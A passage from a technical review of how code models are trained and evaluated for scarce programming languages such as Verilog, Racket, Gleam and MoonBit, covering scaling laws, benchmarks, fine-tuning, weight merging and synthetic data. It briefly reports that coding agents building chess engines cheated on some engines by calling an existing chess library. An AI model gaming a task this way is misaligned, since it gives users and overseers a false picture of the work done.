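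The data exponents, 1.13 to 1.35, are also much larger than the 0.298 that Luo and colleagues found. With these exponents, a corpus 93 times smaller would make the data term between 170 and 450 times as large, instead of 3.9 times. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a higher exponent can be offset by a higher irreducible loss in a fit. Over a limited range, a curve that drops quickly to a high floor can look much like one that drops slowly to a lower floor, and six of the seven languages do have a much higher irreducible loss than the 0.219 in the mixed-language study. But the two curves diverge outside the fitted range, where the scarce languages lie. Even the smallest corpus in the 420 runs had 2 billion tokens, about nine times as many as *VerilogDB*.

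### Adding a second language

A developer who has used up the code in one language can train on it again or add code in another. Yang, Guo and colleagues compared these options by training 28 models on 128 billion tokens each and measuring the loss on the target language. Seven baseline models trained twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language. The other 21, one for each pair of languages, trained once on 64 billion tokens of each.

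Their report of the results contains two errors. They define the gain as the mixed model's loss minus the baseline's and treat positive values as improvements, but a lower loss is better, so the subtraction should be reversed. Their results table also lists the losses under the wrong column headings. In the Java row, for example, 0.7175 appears under Rust, but the text gives it as the loss for Java mixed with C#. Reading the losses in the order Python, TypeScript, Rust, Java, Go, JavaScript, C# reproduces the percentages in the table. The next table uses this corrected order.

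| Target language | Loss, own code seen twice | Best partner | Loss with partner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.903 | C# | 0.718 | 20.6% |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | Python | 0.513 | 5.5% |
| Go | 0.433 | Python | 0.412 | 4.8% |
| Rust | 0.395 | JavaScript | 0.379 | 4.2% |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | Python | 0.512 | 4.2% |
| C# | 0.346 | Python | 0.333 | 3.8% |
| Python | 0.753 | Java | 0.743 | 1.4% |

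Six of the seven languages gained from every partner language. Python gained only from Java and did slightly worse with the other five, with drops ranging from 0.95% with TypeScript to 2.72% with Rust. There was only one model per combination, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The Java result is much larger, but it may reflect the Java baseline as much as the benefit of C#. Java gained 10% to 13% even from Go, Rust, JavaScript and TypeScript, while C# gained only 1.9% from Java. The Java baseline had a loss of 0.903, more than twice Java's fitted irreducible loss of 0.397. Apart from Python, the other languages had baselines within about 20% of their fitted irreducible losses. Training on Java alone seems to have gone poorly, and almost any second language then helped. A gain of about 4% or 5% is more typical.

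#### Shared syntax and shared algorithms

Yang, Guo and colleagues explain the gains mainly by similarity between languages. Java and C# both organise programs into classes and have similar syntax, so a model can reuse patterns from one in the other. Different languages also express the same algorithms, so a model that has learned binary search from Python needs only Go's syntax to write it in Go.

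The results fit the second explanation better. Python was the best partner for four of the six other languages. C# gained twice as much from Python as from Java, even though Python's indentation-based syntax looks less like C#'s than Java's does. This may be partly because the training corpus contained equivalent versions of Python programs in the other languages. A collection of unrelated GitHub projects would have less overlap.

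A further experiment tested shared algorithms more directly. The researchers put each Python program in a single document with its translation into one of the other languages, but never paired two non-Python languages. They then measured how well the models predicted translations between non-Python languages, such as from Java to Go. A model with 7 billion parameters had a loss of 0.076, compared with 0.102 after training on the same programs in random order. The model had apparently learned some correspondences between Java and Go through Python.

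Pairing had a mixed effect on code writing. On MultiPL-E, a set of Python problems translated into other languages, the average pass@1 of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 32.5% to 33.8%. The gain came entirely from Java, which rose from 14.6% to 32.3%, while Python fell from 34.2% to 26.2% and C# from 37.3% to 32.9%. Yang, Guo and colleagues call pairing the best way to organise the data, but these results support that only for translation and for Java.

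They also used their fitted laws to decide how much of each language to include in training. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of each language, and a second on about 27 billion more tokens of Python and fewer of other languages. Average pass@1 was 19.8% for the first model and 21.3% for the second. The second model solved eleven more of the 164 problems in Python, but two fewer in both JavaScript and C#.

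#### Evidence from other kinds of transfer

Other studies confirm that the choice of languages matters. *Cross-Lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (Baltaji et al., 2025) covers between 10 and 41 languages on five tasks, including code generation, code repair and error detection. Overall, models did much better with examples from another language than with none. Java and Go gained most, and Kotlin and JavaScript were especially good sources of examples.

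Examples from another language help less with code generation when they appear only in the prompt. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) cites work by Baltaji and colleagues in which prompts with such examples often did worse than prompts without examples. It also cites evidence that code models represent different languages rather separately, which would limit how much one language can help another.

Ordinary text can also partly replace missing code. Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 runs with two mixtures, containing 30% and 70% text. According to the fitted curves, text helps very small models that have little code, but at 0.94 billion parameters pure code was better at every corpus size. The clearest benefit appears at about 32 million parameters, well below the smallest model they trained, so it is extrapolated from the curves, not measured.

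### Verilog and Racket lie outside the experiments

All seven languages in the scaling study have enough public code that the researchers could collect 64 billion tokens of each. In their 2025 paper, Yang, Guo and colleagues say that low-resource and domain-specific languages remain unexplored, but also that a second language significantly helps most low-resource languages. Applying their results to Verilog or Racket is extrapolation because the languages are different, the corpora are smaller than any in the study, and the proportions are far from half and half, since Verilog is only a tiny fraction of public code.

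Racket is probably the easier case. Its parentheses and word order are very different from Python's, but a Racket program still computes a result step by step, so knowledge of algorithms should carry over. If shared algorithms matter more than shared syntax, as the mixing results suggest, a Racket model could gain a lot from Python code. None of these studies tested this.

Verilog shares some notation with C, including `if`, `else` and most arithmetic operators. The similarity can mislead a model because the same text may mean something else in hardware. The following block counts clock ticks and is supposed to raise a signal when the count reaches ten:

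```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
    count <= count + 4'd1;
    if (count == 4'd10)
        done <= 1'b1;
end
```

Because `<=` delays the update, the comparison still uses the old counter value even though it comes after the addition. `done` therefore becomes 1 when the counter goes from 10 to 11, one tick later than a C programmer would expect. Both lines are valid Verilog, so the mistake would compile, and only a testbench that checks the exact tick would catch it.

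Algorithms also carry over only partly. In C, a loop that adds 256 numbers reuses the processor's adder. If a model copies the loop into a clocked Verilog block, the synthesis tool unrolls it into a long chain of adders that must all finish within one clock tick. The sum is correct, but the clock may have to run very slowly. An engineer would often use one adder and a register over 256 ticks instead. Training on more C code would help a model learn the loop but not this trade-off between time and hardware.

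### Popularity and pass rates

Benchmarks that cover many languages test whether a model's code works. Researchers built MultiPL-E by translating two sets of short Python problems and their tests into 19 languages. Joel and colleagues compared models' MultiPL-E scores on a public leaderboard in September 2024, and most models did much better in Python and Java than in R and Julia. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) describes the same pattern across several such benchmarks, with Python, Java and JavaScript ahead of Rust, Julia, Haskell and Perl.

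McEval, another early benchmark, has about 2,000 tasks written by people. It uses different tasks for each language, so a low score in one language may only reflect harder tasks. Giagnorio and colleagues adapted McEval into a harder test for their study of Gleam and MoonBit.

#### The same problems in twelve languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models the same programming-contest tasks in twelve languages. Programs read input and print output as plain text, so the same tests work for every language. The main comparison used tasks published between February and May 2025, to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. Across 24 openly available models, average pass@1 was 48.2% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, between 33% and 39% in most other languages, and below 29% in Scala.

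Performance broadly follows the amount of public code, but not closely. Baartmans and colleagues counted more Java files than Python files on GitHub, yet models scored lower in Java. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that developers use mainly Python when they train models to reason through problems. One model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, solved 64.4% of the tasks in Python, 44.2% in C++, 11.5% in Go and 2.8% in Rust. Public repositories contain a lot of Go and Rust, so a general shortage of code can't explain the low scores in those languages.

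OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model on average, had scores that varied much less between languages. It solved 71.1% of problems in Python, 71.0% in Kotlin and 70.5% in Rust, and did clearly worse only in C# (57.3%) and Scala (54.1%). C# is one of the more popular languages in the test, so popularity doesn't explain its low score either.

Some differences in performance between languages have little to do with knowledge of a language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the tasks in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is JavaScript with added types. A plausible cause is how the model's JavaScript programs read input. Ivanova and colleagues warn that such formatting failures can distort comparisons.

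#### When Racket scores higher than Python

The results in *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seem at first to contradict the pattern that models do better in languages with more public code. The benchmark's 3,920 problems are divided almost evenly among 20 languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solved 40.3% of the Python problems, 68.9% of the Racket problems and 80.3% of the Elixir problems, although Elixir has far less public code than Python.

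The selection of problems can explain much of the reversal. Chou and colleagues had a small model attempt every problem ten times and removed those it always solved. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems. A small model that knows little Racket would fail even on easy Racket problems, which would then stay in the benchmark. The Racket set would therefore be easier for any model that does know the language.

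Results from weaker models support this reading. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, solved 28.1% of the problems in Python and only 13.3% in Racket, while Claude Opus 4 solved a larger share in Racket than in Python. Both models were given the same problems, so Claude Opus 4 must be much better at Racket, relative to Python, than Qwen3-8B is. This suggests that scarce code hurts small models more than large ones.

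#### Whole programs by coding agents

Newer systems can write entire programs in rare languages. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex build chess engines in 17 languages, ranging from mainstream to specialised and deliberately eccentric. The agents were given no chess knowledge or instructions on how to build the engine. They built at least one working engine with many features in every language, though they cheated on a few of the 34 engines by calling an existing chess library.

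Only engines in mainstream compiled languages played strongly. Chess engines search huge numbers of positions, and compiled programs usually do this faster, so part of the difference probably comes from the languages' speed rather than the agents' knowledge of them.

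## Training further on a small corpus of real code

Niche languages have too little code to train a model from scratch, so developers usually take a finished model and either continue its pre-training or fine-tune it on whatever real code exists. In their study of Gleam and MoonBit, Giagnorio and colleagues compared these two methods with ones that use less compute because they only change the prompt.

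### Gleam, MoonBit and seven better-known languages

To compare nine languages, from Python to MoonBit, on identical tasks, the researchers translated HumanEval (154 usable problems) and MBPP (355), two sets of short problems from MultiPL-E, into Gleam and MoonBit. Because many of these problems are easy, they also built a harder benchmark, McEval-Hard, from the tasks that McEval rates as hard in its 40 languages. They removed duplicates, tasks without tests and tasks that suit only one language, leaving 227. ChatGPT drafted the translations, but its Gleam and MoonBit code was so poor that the tests needed major repairs by hand. The creator of Gleam checked 50 of the tasks and found no major errors.

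Four models from 2024 and 2025 attempted every task ten times: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and the 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3. Average pass@1 was 79% in the high-resource languages, 62% in the low-resource ones and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit. On the hard tasks, scores ranged from 59% to 89% in Python and Java and from 27% to 84% in the low-resource languages, but no model exceeded 1.1% in Gleam or MoonBit. Much of the 9% average came from trivial tasks such as the cube-volume problem.

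Popularity alone doesn't explain the scores. The models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, although R has almost twice as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python helps. Even in Racket, the least popular of the low-resource languages, the models solved 28% to 52% of the hard tasks.

Most of the wrong answers in Gleam and MoonBit had syntax errors, which accounted for about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. In the other languages, the share was typically below 10%, except in Java, where it reached about 30%. A program with a syntax error never runs, so these scores don't measure how often the models chose the right algorithm.

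Newer models may have been trained on much more Gleam than these four, so the near-zero scores are probably out of date for Gleam. They remain relevant to companies whose private languages never reach GitHub.

### Examples, documentation, fine-tuning and further pre-training

The researchers collected Gleam code from repositories created after the language's first stable release in March 2024, and MoonBit files created in 2025. To remove contamination, they deleted every file containing a function that shared its name with one in the benchmarks, then searched the rest for any run of eight tokens that also appeared in a benchmark task. One researcher inspected the matches by hand and removed the real cases of contamination. With the official documentation added, the corpora held 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.

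Fine-tuning could use only functions that came with a written description. The researchers found 13,534 of these in Gleam (3.6 million tokens) and 2,444 in MoonBit (0.5 million tokens).

They also tried two ways of helping a model without training it. In the first, they put five worked examples in the prompt, choosing the functions most similar to the task. In the second, a small model wrote a plan for the task, turned each step into a question such as how to sort a list, and searched the documentation for answers. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder, the only model they tested with every method.

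| Treatment of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Gleam, hard tasks | MoonBit, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Manual written for the benchmark tasks | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning the instruct model | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training of the base model | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus the weight difference | 26.1% | 32.6% |

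Across all four models, the examples helped slightly more often than the documentation. They reduced syntax errors by 15%, compared with 9% for the documentation. The manual was a test of how much prompting could help, because it covered every feature that the benchmark tasks needed, which a developer couldn't know in advance. It still added little on the hard tasks. Each test was a single request for a function, so the results may not apply to agents that can run a compiler and correct their errors.

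Further pre-training beat fine-tuning on all three benchmarks in both languages, but it also used about eight times as many tokens in Gleam and 27 times as many in MoonBit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model learns more per token from raw files than from described functions, but it does show that a developer with few described functions gets much worse results by leaving out the other code.

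Scores rose more for MoonBit than for Gleam, even though the MoonBit corpus was half the size. This could be because MoonBit resembles Rust, which the models could already write, or because MoonBit's designers intended it to be easy for AI to write.

### Adding the instruction training back

Further pre-training works best on a base model. It can destroy an instruct model's ability to carry out requests, because it trains the model only to predict the next token of source files and changes the same weights that instruction training had adjusted. Researchers call this gradual loss catastrophic forgetting. Repeating the instruction training would restore the model's ability to follow instructions, but it is expensive and the data is usually private.

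Giagnorio and colleagues tried a cheaper repair that others had developed for ordinary language tasks. It needs three models of the same size and structure: the original base model, the developer's instruct version of it, and a copy of the base model after further pre-training on the scarce language. The new model's weights are

new model = adapted base + (instruction model − base)

The calculation applies to each weight separately. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruct model and 0.46 after training on Gleam. Instruction training added 0.03, so the new value is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. The procedure takes one subtraction and one addition per weight, so it can run without a GPU. It relies on the two changes not interfering much with each other, which the arithmetic does not guarantee.

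The researchers tested the method on Qwen 2.5 Coder with 32 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 8 billion. Averaged over both models and both languages, adding the weight difference raised pass@1 on the hard tasks from about 15% after further pre-training to just above 25%. On the Gleam version of HumanEval, Qwen 2.5 Coder's score rose from 33.0% to 56.2%. The only combination without a gain was Qwen 3 on hard MoonBit tasks, where the score stayed at about 20%.

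Some of this gain may come from reasoning as well as instruction-following. The instruct version of Qwen 3 reasons through a problem before answering, and the weight difference probably carried over some of that ability. On hard Gleam tasks, this model's score rose from 4.4% to 22.3%.

With the weight difference added, Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 32.6% of the hard tasks in MoonBit, almost the same as its 33.0% in Racket without any help. In Python it solved 70.6%.

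*ChipAlign* (2024) uses a related idea in chip design. It merges a chip-design model with an instruction model by interpolating between their weights.

### Model size and what the model already knows

Fine-tuning doesn't always help. *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) tested it on R and Racket with five open models from two families, DeepSeek Coder and Meta's Code Llama. The paper compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt: worked examples, examples of Python code translated into the target language, and a list of translation rules. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval for the unaided model, the best of the three prompts and plain fine-tuning.

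| Model | R: unaided | R: best prompt | R: fine-tuned | Racket: unaided | Racket: best prompt | Racket: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 29.6 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 20.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | 13.9 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| Code Llama 13B | 15.2 | 19.7 | 16.6 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 30.2 | 38.3 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 28.0 |

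The smallest model gained most from fine-tuning and almost nothing from prompts, probably because it couldn't make use of long instructions. For the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, prompts worked better in R and fine-tuning worked better in Racket. Fine-tuning made the largest model worse in both languages, while prompts improved it by 4 to 8 points. Prompts also raised the score of GitHub Copilot, a commercial tool that outsiders can't fine-tune, from 32.7% to 41.1% in R.

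If anything, the comparison favored fine-tuning, because the researchers tested each model on the benchmark after every pass through the data and reported its best result. The largest model did worse even by that measure.

They suggest that about 40,000 functions per language were too few to update so many weights properly. The origin of the functions may also matter. StarCoder, an older model with 15 billion parameters, translated them from Python, so they were not real R or Racket code, and a stronger model could get worse by imitating them.

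This seems to conflict with the Gleam and MoonBit results, where fine-tuning improved models of about the same size. The likely difference is how much existing ability fine-tuning could damage. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek Coder 33B solved about a third of the Racket problems, while Qwen solved almost none of the hard Gleam tasks.

### Small models for completing Pharo code

Pharo, a language descended from Smalltalk, has only about 2,000 public repositories. Its syntax is unusual. For example, `if` is an ordinary method call, not part of the grammar. In *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, Kier, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that suggests code while a programmer types, so it had to be small enough to respond within about a second on a laptop.

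The researchers began with 748 repositories under the permissive MIT licence and kept the 415 that still loaded in recent versions of Pharo. These contained 387,159 methods, most of them very short. The researchers trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in two steps. In the further pre-training, a quarter of the methods appeared whole, and the rest had a gap of 3 to 10 tokens for the model to fill. Each gap was a complete syntactic unit, such as an expression in parentheses. In the fine-tuning, gaps began at a random point and ran to the end of the statement, as they would if a programmer paused mid-line.

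The table shows the share of gaps that the models filled correctly, as judged by tests, in a Pharo translation of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

| Model | Gap is a complete unit | Gap starts at a random point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, original | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| After further pre-training | 89.1% | 27.7% |
| After fine-tuning as well | 89.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 92.0% | 45.1% |
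| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1% | 51.5% |

Further pre-training alone made the model much worse at filling gaps that start at a random point. Fine-tuning fixed this, and the small model then slightly outperformed two far larger ones on these gaps. But only the small model had been trained on this exact format, so the comparison partly reflects familiarity with the test.

In a second test on real changes from GitHub, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to what the programmers had written, but Kier and colleagues warn that it may have been trained on the same repositories. When the prompt included other methods that the programmer had changed in the same commit, the similarity of the small model's suggestions to the original code rose from 60 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. Random methods from the same repository raised it only to 66.

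Training was the smaller part of the work. The researchers also had to write a parser for Pharo, build the benchmarks, and check repositories against five versions of the language. They expect to reuse these tools when they adapt newer models.

### VeriGen, an early Verilog model

VeriGen was among the first attempts to train a large language model on real Verilog. Its corpus, described in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), combined about 50,000 files (300 MB) from GitHub with about 100 MB of text from textbooks. The researchers trained five models with between 345 million and 16 billion parameters. A single pass through the data took six days on three GPUs for the largest model.

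Thakur and colleagues call this fine-tuning, but it was closer to further pre-training because the models learned to continue Verilog text rather than answer requests. According to the model card for *VeriGen*, plain commands, such as a request for a two-way multiplexer, don't work well. A user has to begin the module's header and let the model complete it.

The test had 17 problems, from a simple wire to small state machines. Training on the GitHub files alone raised the share of the 16-billion-parameter model's answers that compiled from 13% to 94% on basic problems and from 24% to 60% on advanced ones. The share that also passed the tests rose from under 9% to between 72% and 75% on basic problems, and from under 2% to between 25% and 29% on advanced ones, so most of the advanced designs still didn't work.

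The model did better overall than OpenAI's Codex, the leading commercial code model of the time, but newer commercial models soon matched or passed it. In *VeriGen* (Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023), the same model scored about 0.40 on these problems, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for GPT-4.

The researchers reported each model's results at whichever randomness setting worked best, which inflates every model's scores. The test problems also came from classroom exercises and the HDLBits website, whose solutions students often publish on GitHub. The filters removed duplicates and long files, but neither step would remove a solution to a test problem.

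Outsiders can investigate this, because the weights, the training scripts and the GitHub part of the data are public. They can also investigate how the data was checked for duplicates, since the papers describe a search for near-duplicates with the Jaccard index, while the dataset card for *VeriGen* mentions only exact duplicates, ignoring spaces. However, nobody can repeat the comparison with Codex, since OpenAI has withdrawn the model. HDLBits also doesn't publish the testbenches behind a second, larger test.

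Many later Verilog models are harder to check because their weights are closed. Yang and colleagues list 15 such models, including FreeV. Outsiders therefore can't measure for themselves how rarely FreeV copies protected designs.

### ChipNeMo and NVIDIA's private data

NVIDIA has internal data that public projects lack. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) further pre-trained three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on about 24 billion tokens, mostly internal code, hardware specifications and documentation. That is about 100 times the size of the cleaned Verilog in *VerilogDB*, though only part of it is RTL. The largest model needed 20,500 GPU hours, about 1.2% of what Meta had used for the original training. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 128,000 general conversations and 1,400 chip-design examples.

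ChipNeMo is an assistant for engineers, and none of the three applications tested was writing Verilog modules. Human raters judged its answers to questions about NVIDIA's designs better than GPT-4's, and it also wrote better scripts for two chip-design tools. GPT-4 was better at summarising bug reports, which needs less specialist knowledge.

The scripts come closest to a no-resource language. One of the tools is NVIDIA's own and has a Python interface. GPT-4 and the original Llama 2 chat model solved almost none of the automatically graded tasks for this tool, because they had not been trained on its functions. ChipNeMo solved more than 70% of the simple scripts when given five attempts, since it could combine Llama's knowledge of Python with the names and rules it had learned from internal code.

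Searching the company's documents provided some of the same benefit without training. On a seven-point scale, ChipNeMo's answers to engineers' questions scored 3.31 points higher than those of the Llama 2 chat model of the same size. When both models received passages from the documents, the gap narrowed to 1.81 points.

Liu and colleagues also tried further pre-training on the chat version of Llama 2 instead of the base version, but the resulting model was useless for later tasks. Giagnorio and colleagues had relied on earlier research as evidence of this danger, and the ChipNeMo result is a direct example from chip design.

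Outsiders can check very little of this because the corpus, one of the tools and the source documents for the questions are internal. The paper's abstract reports no loss of general ability, but its results section describes a slight drop on general academic tests.

More recently, developers have tried to avoid adapting a finished model. *InCoder-32B* (2026) presents a single model for chip design, GPU code, embedded systems and other industrial fields. According to *InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026), the model's developers added the industrial code during annealing, a late phase of pre-training, and in later stages used synthetic reasoning data and feedback from running the code.

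### Memorising, forgetting and narrow habits

A large model can memorise a small corpus instead of learning general rules from it. The MoonBit corpus has 13.7 million tokens, so Qwen 2.5 Coder has more than 2,000 parameters for each of them, and it went through the data five times. Giagnorio and colleagues limited the risk of memorisation with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Their scores after three and five passes differed by at most 3.4 points, so the extra passes did little harm. ChipNeMo's developers did see memorisation when they repeated their 1,400 chip-design examples more than once during fine-tuning. The model soon began to answer new questions with irrelevant answers from the training set.

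In ChipNeMo's tests, limiting the number of trainable weights with LoRA left the models far less accurate on chip-design questions than full training did, even when LoRA added 211 million parameters. Liu and colleagues instead used a low learning rate, which keeps each adjustment to the weights small. A higher rate produced a lower loss on the chip data but worse results on every benchmark except coding.

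Forgetting can also affect other programming languages. After training their models on Gleam and MoonBit, Giagnorio and colleagues reported scores only in those two languages, so it is unclear how much Python or Java the models lost. This matters to a company that uses a private language alongside Python. One precaution is rehearsal, which means mixing earlier material into the new training data. Kier and colleagues added a random 20% sample of the earlier kind of example during fine-tuning, and the model kept almost all of its skill at filling complete units.

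A small corpus also reflects the habits of few people. The MoonBit code came from only 262 repositories, averaging about 50,000 tokens each, compared with about 13,000 in Gleam. A few productive programmers can therefore determine which libraries, names and idioms a model prefers. Filters for recent code make this worse, because removing outdated syntax also removes authors.

In Verilog, such a habit could change how a circuit behaves. Thakur and colleagues note that some of their prompts did not specify the type of reset. A model given such a prompt is likely to choose the type that appears more often in its corpus. If students who had learned from the same textbook wrote most of that corpus, the model would repeat the textbook's choice, even in a chip whose other modules use the opposite one. Pass@1 seldom reveals this bias, because a testbench that accepts both types counts both as correct.

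## How synthetic training code is made and checked

Real code in niche languages is scarce and rarely comes with descriptions, so developers use models and conversion tools to make some or all of each training example. The methods differ in how much real code they keep. They range from having a model add only a description to a module that an engineer wrote to having a program generate both the problem and the answer by fixed rules.

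### Real code with a model-written description

MG-Verilog and PyraNet, like most Verilog datasets, pair collected modules with model-written descriptions. Rajabi and colleagues report that 24.7% of PyraNet's descriptions are empty or contain only "0".

Developers can test a description of a module by having a second model write the module from the description alone, then using a program to compare the result with the original code. To train the Verilog model CodeV-R1, developers did this for about 150,000 snippets from GitHub. DeepSeek-V3 described each snippet, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a new module from the description, and a simulator fed both modules the same random inputs. Only pairs with identical outputs went into the data for reinforcement learning, but the 87,000 pairs for fine-tuning didn't have to pass this test. VeriThoughts replaced the random simulation with a formal check over 50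 clock ticks, and it labeled the pairs that failed and kept them in the dataset.

In VeriLadder, Rajabi and colleagues instead repair the failing descriptions. Their procedure raised the share of matching RTLCoder modules to 78.2%. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna first lists what each output does, using facts about ports, clocks and resets that Yosys extracts from the code, and then rewrites the description. Claude Haiku 5.5 writes the module five times from the new description alone. If no attempt is equivalent to the original, gpt-6-luna receives an input on which an attempt and the original differ and revises the description, at most twice.

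One module adds two 8-bit numbers and outputs 255 if the sum is too large for 8 bits. The first rewritten description wrongly stated that the sum wraps around. The checker found that the original outputs 255 and the rebuilt module outputs 127 for inputs 255 and 128. After the revision, all five attempts matched the original.

The repaired description follows the code even when the code is wrong. Another RTLCoder instruction specifies the AND of four inputs, but the paired module computes a NOR. A repaired description would specify the NOR, which makes the pair consistent but keeps the wrong circuit. The dataset labels such contradictory pairs so that users can remove them.

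The RTLCoder modules are small and were written by a language model. The repair worked for 87.4% of the smallest third, 64.5% of the largest third, and 60.8% of files with several modules. It would probably work less often on real code, since the designs in PyraNet, which mostly come from real projects, are about twice as large.

### Code converted by a tool

The converters behind *OpenRTLSet* translate human-written code into another language while keeping its logic. They follow fixed rules, so the output should behave like the original, but they fail on most C and C++ projects.

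Rule-based translation works better on small, simple pieces of code than on whole programs. MultiPL-T therefore uses a model to translate each program and a rule-based tool to translate its tests.

### Tested programs translated by a model

Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) used MultiPL-T to make training data for Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket (*Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*). They started from the 22.3 million Python functions in The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. About 5.4 million had a docstring, a comment that describes what the function does. Of these, 459,000 returned a value, used only the standard library and passed a type checker. Removing unfinished functions and benchmark problems left 432,000.

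The code model StarCoder then wrote five sets of tests for each function. Each test checked that a certain input gives a certain output. The researchers ran the tests on the Python function, deleted the tests that failed, and kept the function only if the remaining tests ran at least 90% of its lines. This left 133,168 functions.

The model writes the tests from both the docstring and the code, so they can expose contradictions between the two. If the docstring says the function counts the letter X but the code counts Y, some tests will check for X and others for Y. The tests based on the docstring fail, so the function is more likely to be discarded.

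StarCoderBase, a sister model, translated each function from a prompt containing the docstring, the function's first line in the target language, and the original Python code as a comment. It wrote 50 versions of each function, or 100 in OCaml, where it failed more often. The researchers kept every version that passed all the translated tests and then removed near-copies. The final datasets range from 37,592 functions in R to 48,194 in Lua, with 40,510 in Racket and 43,401 in OCaml.

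The tests can be translated because each one only compares two values. A Python test that `add(2, 3)` equals 5 becomes a Racket test that `(add 2 3)` equals 5. The translation tool needs rules for numbers, strings, lists and other simple data, but not for loops, classes or libraries, and it reports an error when no rule applies. Translating tests to OCaml also requires types. If a Python function accepts either a string or `None`, the OCaml version must be called with `Some "y"`, not `"y"`, so the researchers inferred types from the values in the tests.

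This approach is harder to apply to Verilog because a clocked module doesn't return a value, and a test must also specify the clock tick at which the output should appear. A Python test doesn't include that timing.

The table shows pass@1 on the MultiPL-E problems before and after fine-tuning on the translated functions.

| Language | StarCoderBase 15B: before | After | Code Llama 70B: before | After |
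|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCaml | 6.9% | 19.9% | 23.2% | 29.3% |
| Racket | 11.8% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 33.1% |
| R | 10.2% | 17.3% | 23.0% | 28.5% |
| Julia | 21.1% | 35.2% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| Lua | 26.6% | 31.0% | 41.7% | 44.9% |

The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the models after every pass through the data and reported the best result. Still, both models improved in all five languages. Data from a model with 15 billion parameters even improved one with 70 billion. This was possible because the tests select the correct translations from many attempts, so the selected code is much better than the small model's average answer.

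The same data doesn't help every model. Cassano and colleagues raised the Racket score of the base version of DeepSeek Coder 33B from 23.3% to 36.6%. Giagnorio and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek Coder model of the same size, apparently on the same functions, but it got worse at Racket. Their model had started nine points higher, probably because it had already been trained to follow instructions.

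Every training example is a single function that uses only the standard library. To test whether training on such examples narrows a model's abilities, Cassano and colleagues wrote 14 new problems that involve existing types, helper functions or external libraries. StarCoderBase 15B improved from 28.4% to 41.3% in Racket but fell from 50.6% to 42.9% in OCaml. With so few problems, either change could be partly due to chance.

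The translated code also keeps some Python habits. Two experienced Racket teachers graded 35 pairs of working programs without knowing which model wrote them. The average style score was 89.5% for the original small model and 85.2% for the fine-tuned one, which more often used loops where Racket programmers would use recursion.

Making the datasets took about 10,000 GPU hours, nearly three times as many as all the fine-tuning runs combined, although other developers can reuse the data. *CodeChemist* (2026) requires no training and instead uses tests from a programming language with plenty of training data while the model answers a request.

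#### Bridge-Coder

*Bridge-Coder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also used a well-known language as an intermediate step, but without tests. Meta's Llama 3 70B first assessed whether a task suited the target language, then solved it in Python with explanatory comments, and finally wrote the target code using the Python version as a reference. The researchers trained DeepSeek Coder on these examples in two stages. The first stage gave the model each task with its Python solution, and the second gave it only the task.

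Average pass@1 on HumanEval in R, D, Bash and Racket rose from 23.6% to 42.3%, compared with 33.4% after training on code that Llama had written directly in the target language. Part of the difference comes from the order of training. In R and D, where the researchers reported separate results, the Python step added about five points and the two-stage training another five.

Zhang and colleagues do not describe running the generated code, so some of it was probably wrong. The gains show that imperfect examples can still make a model a good deal better at a language it handles poorly.

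### Problems inspired by a real fragment

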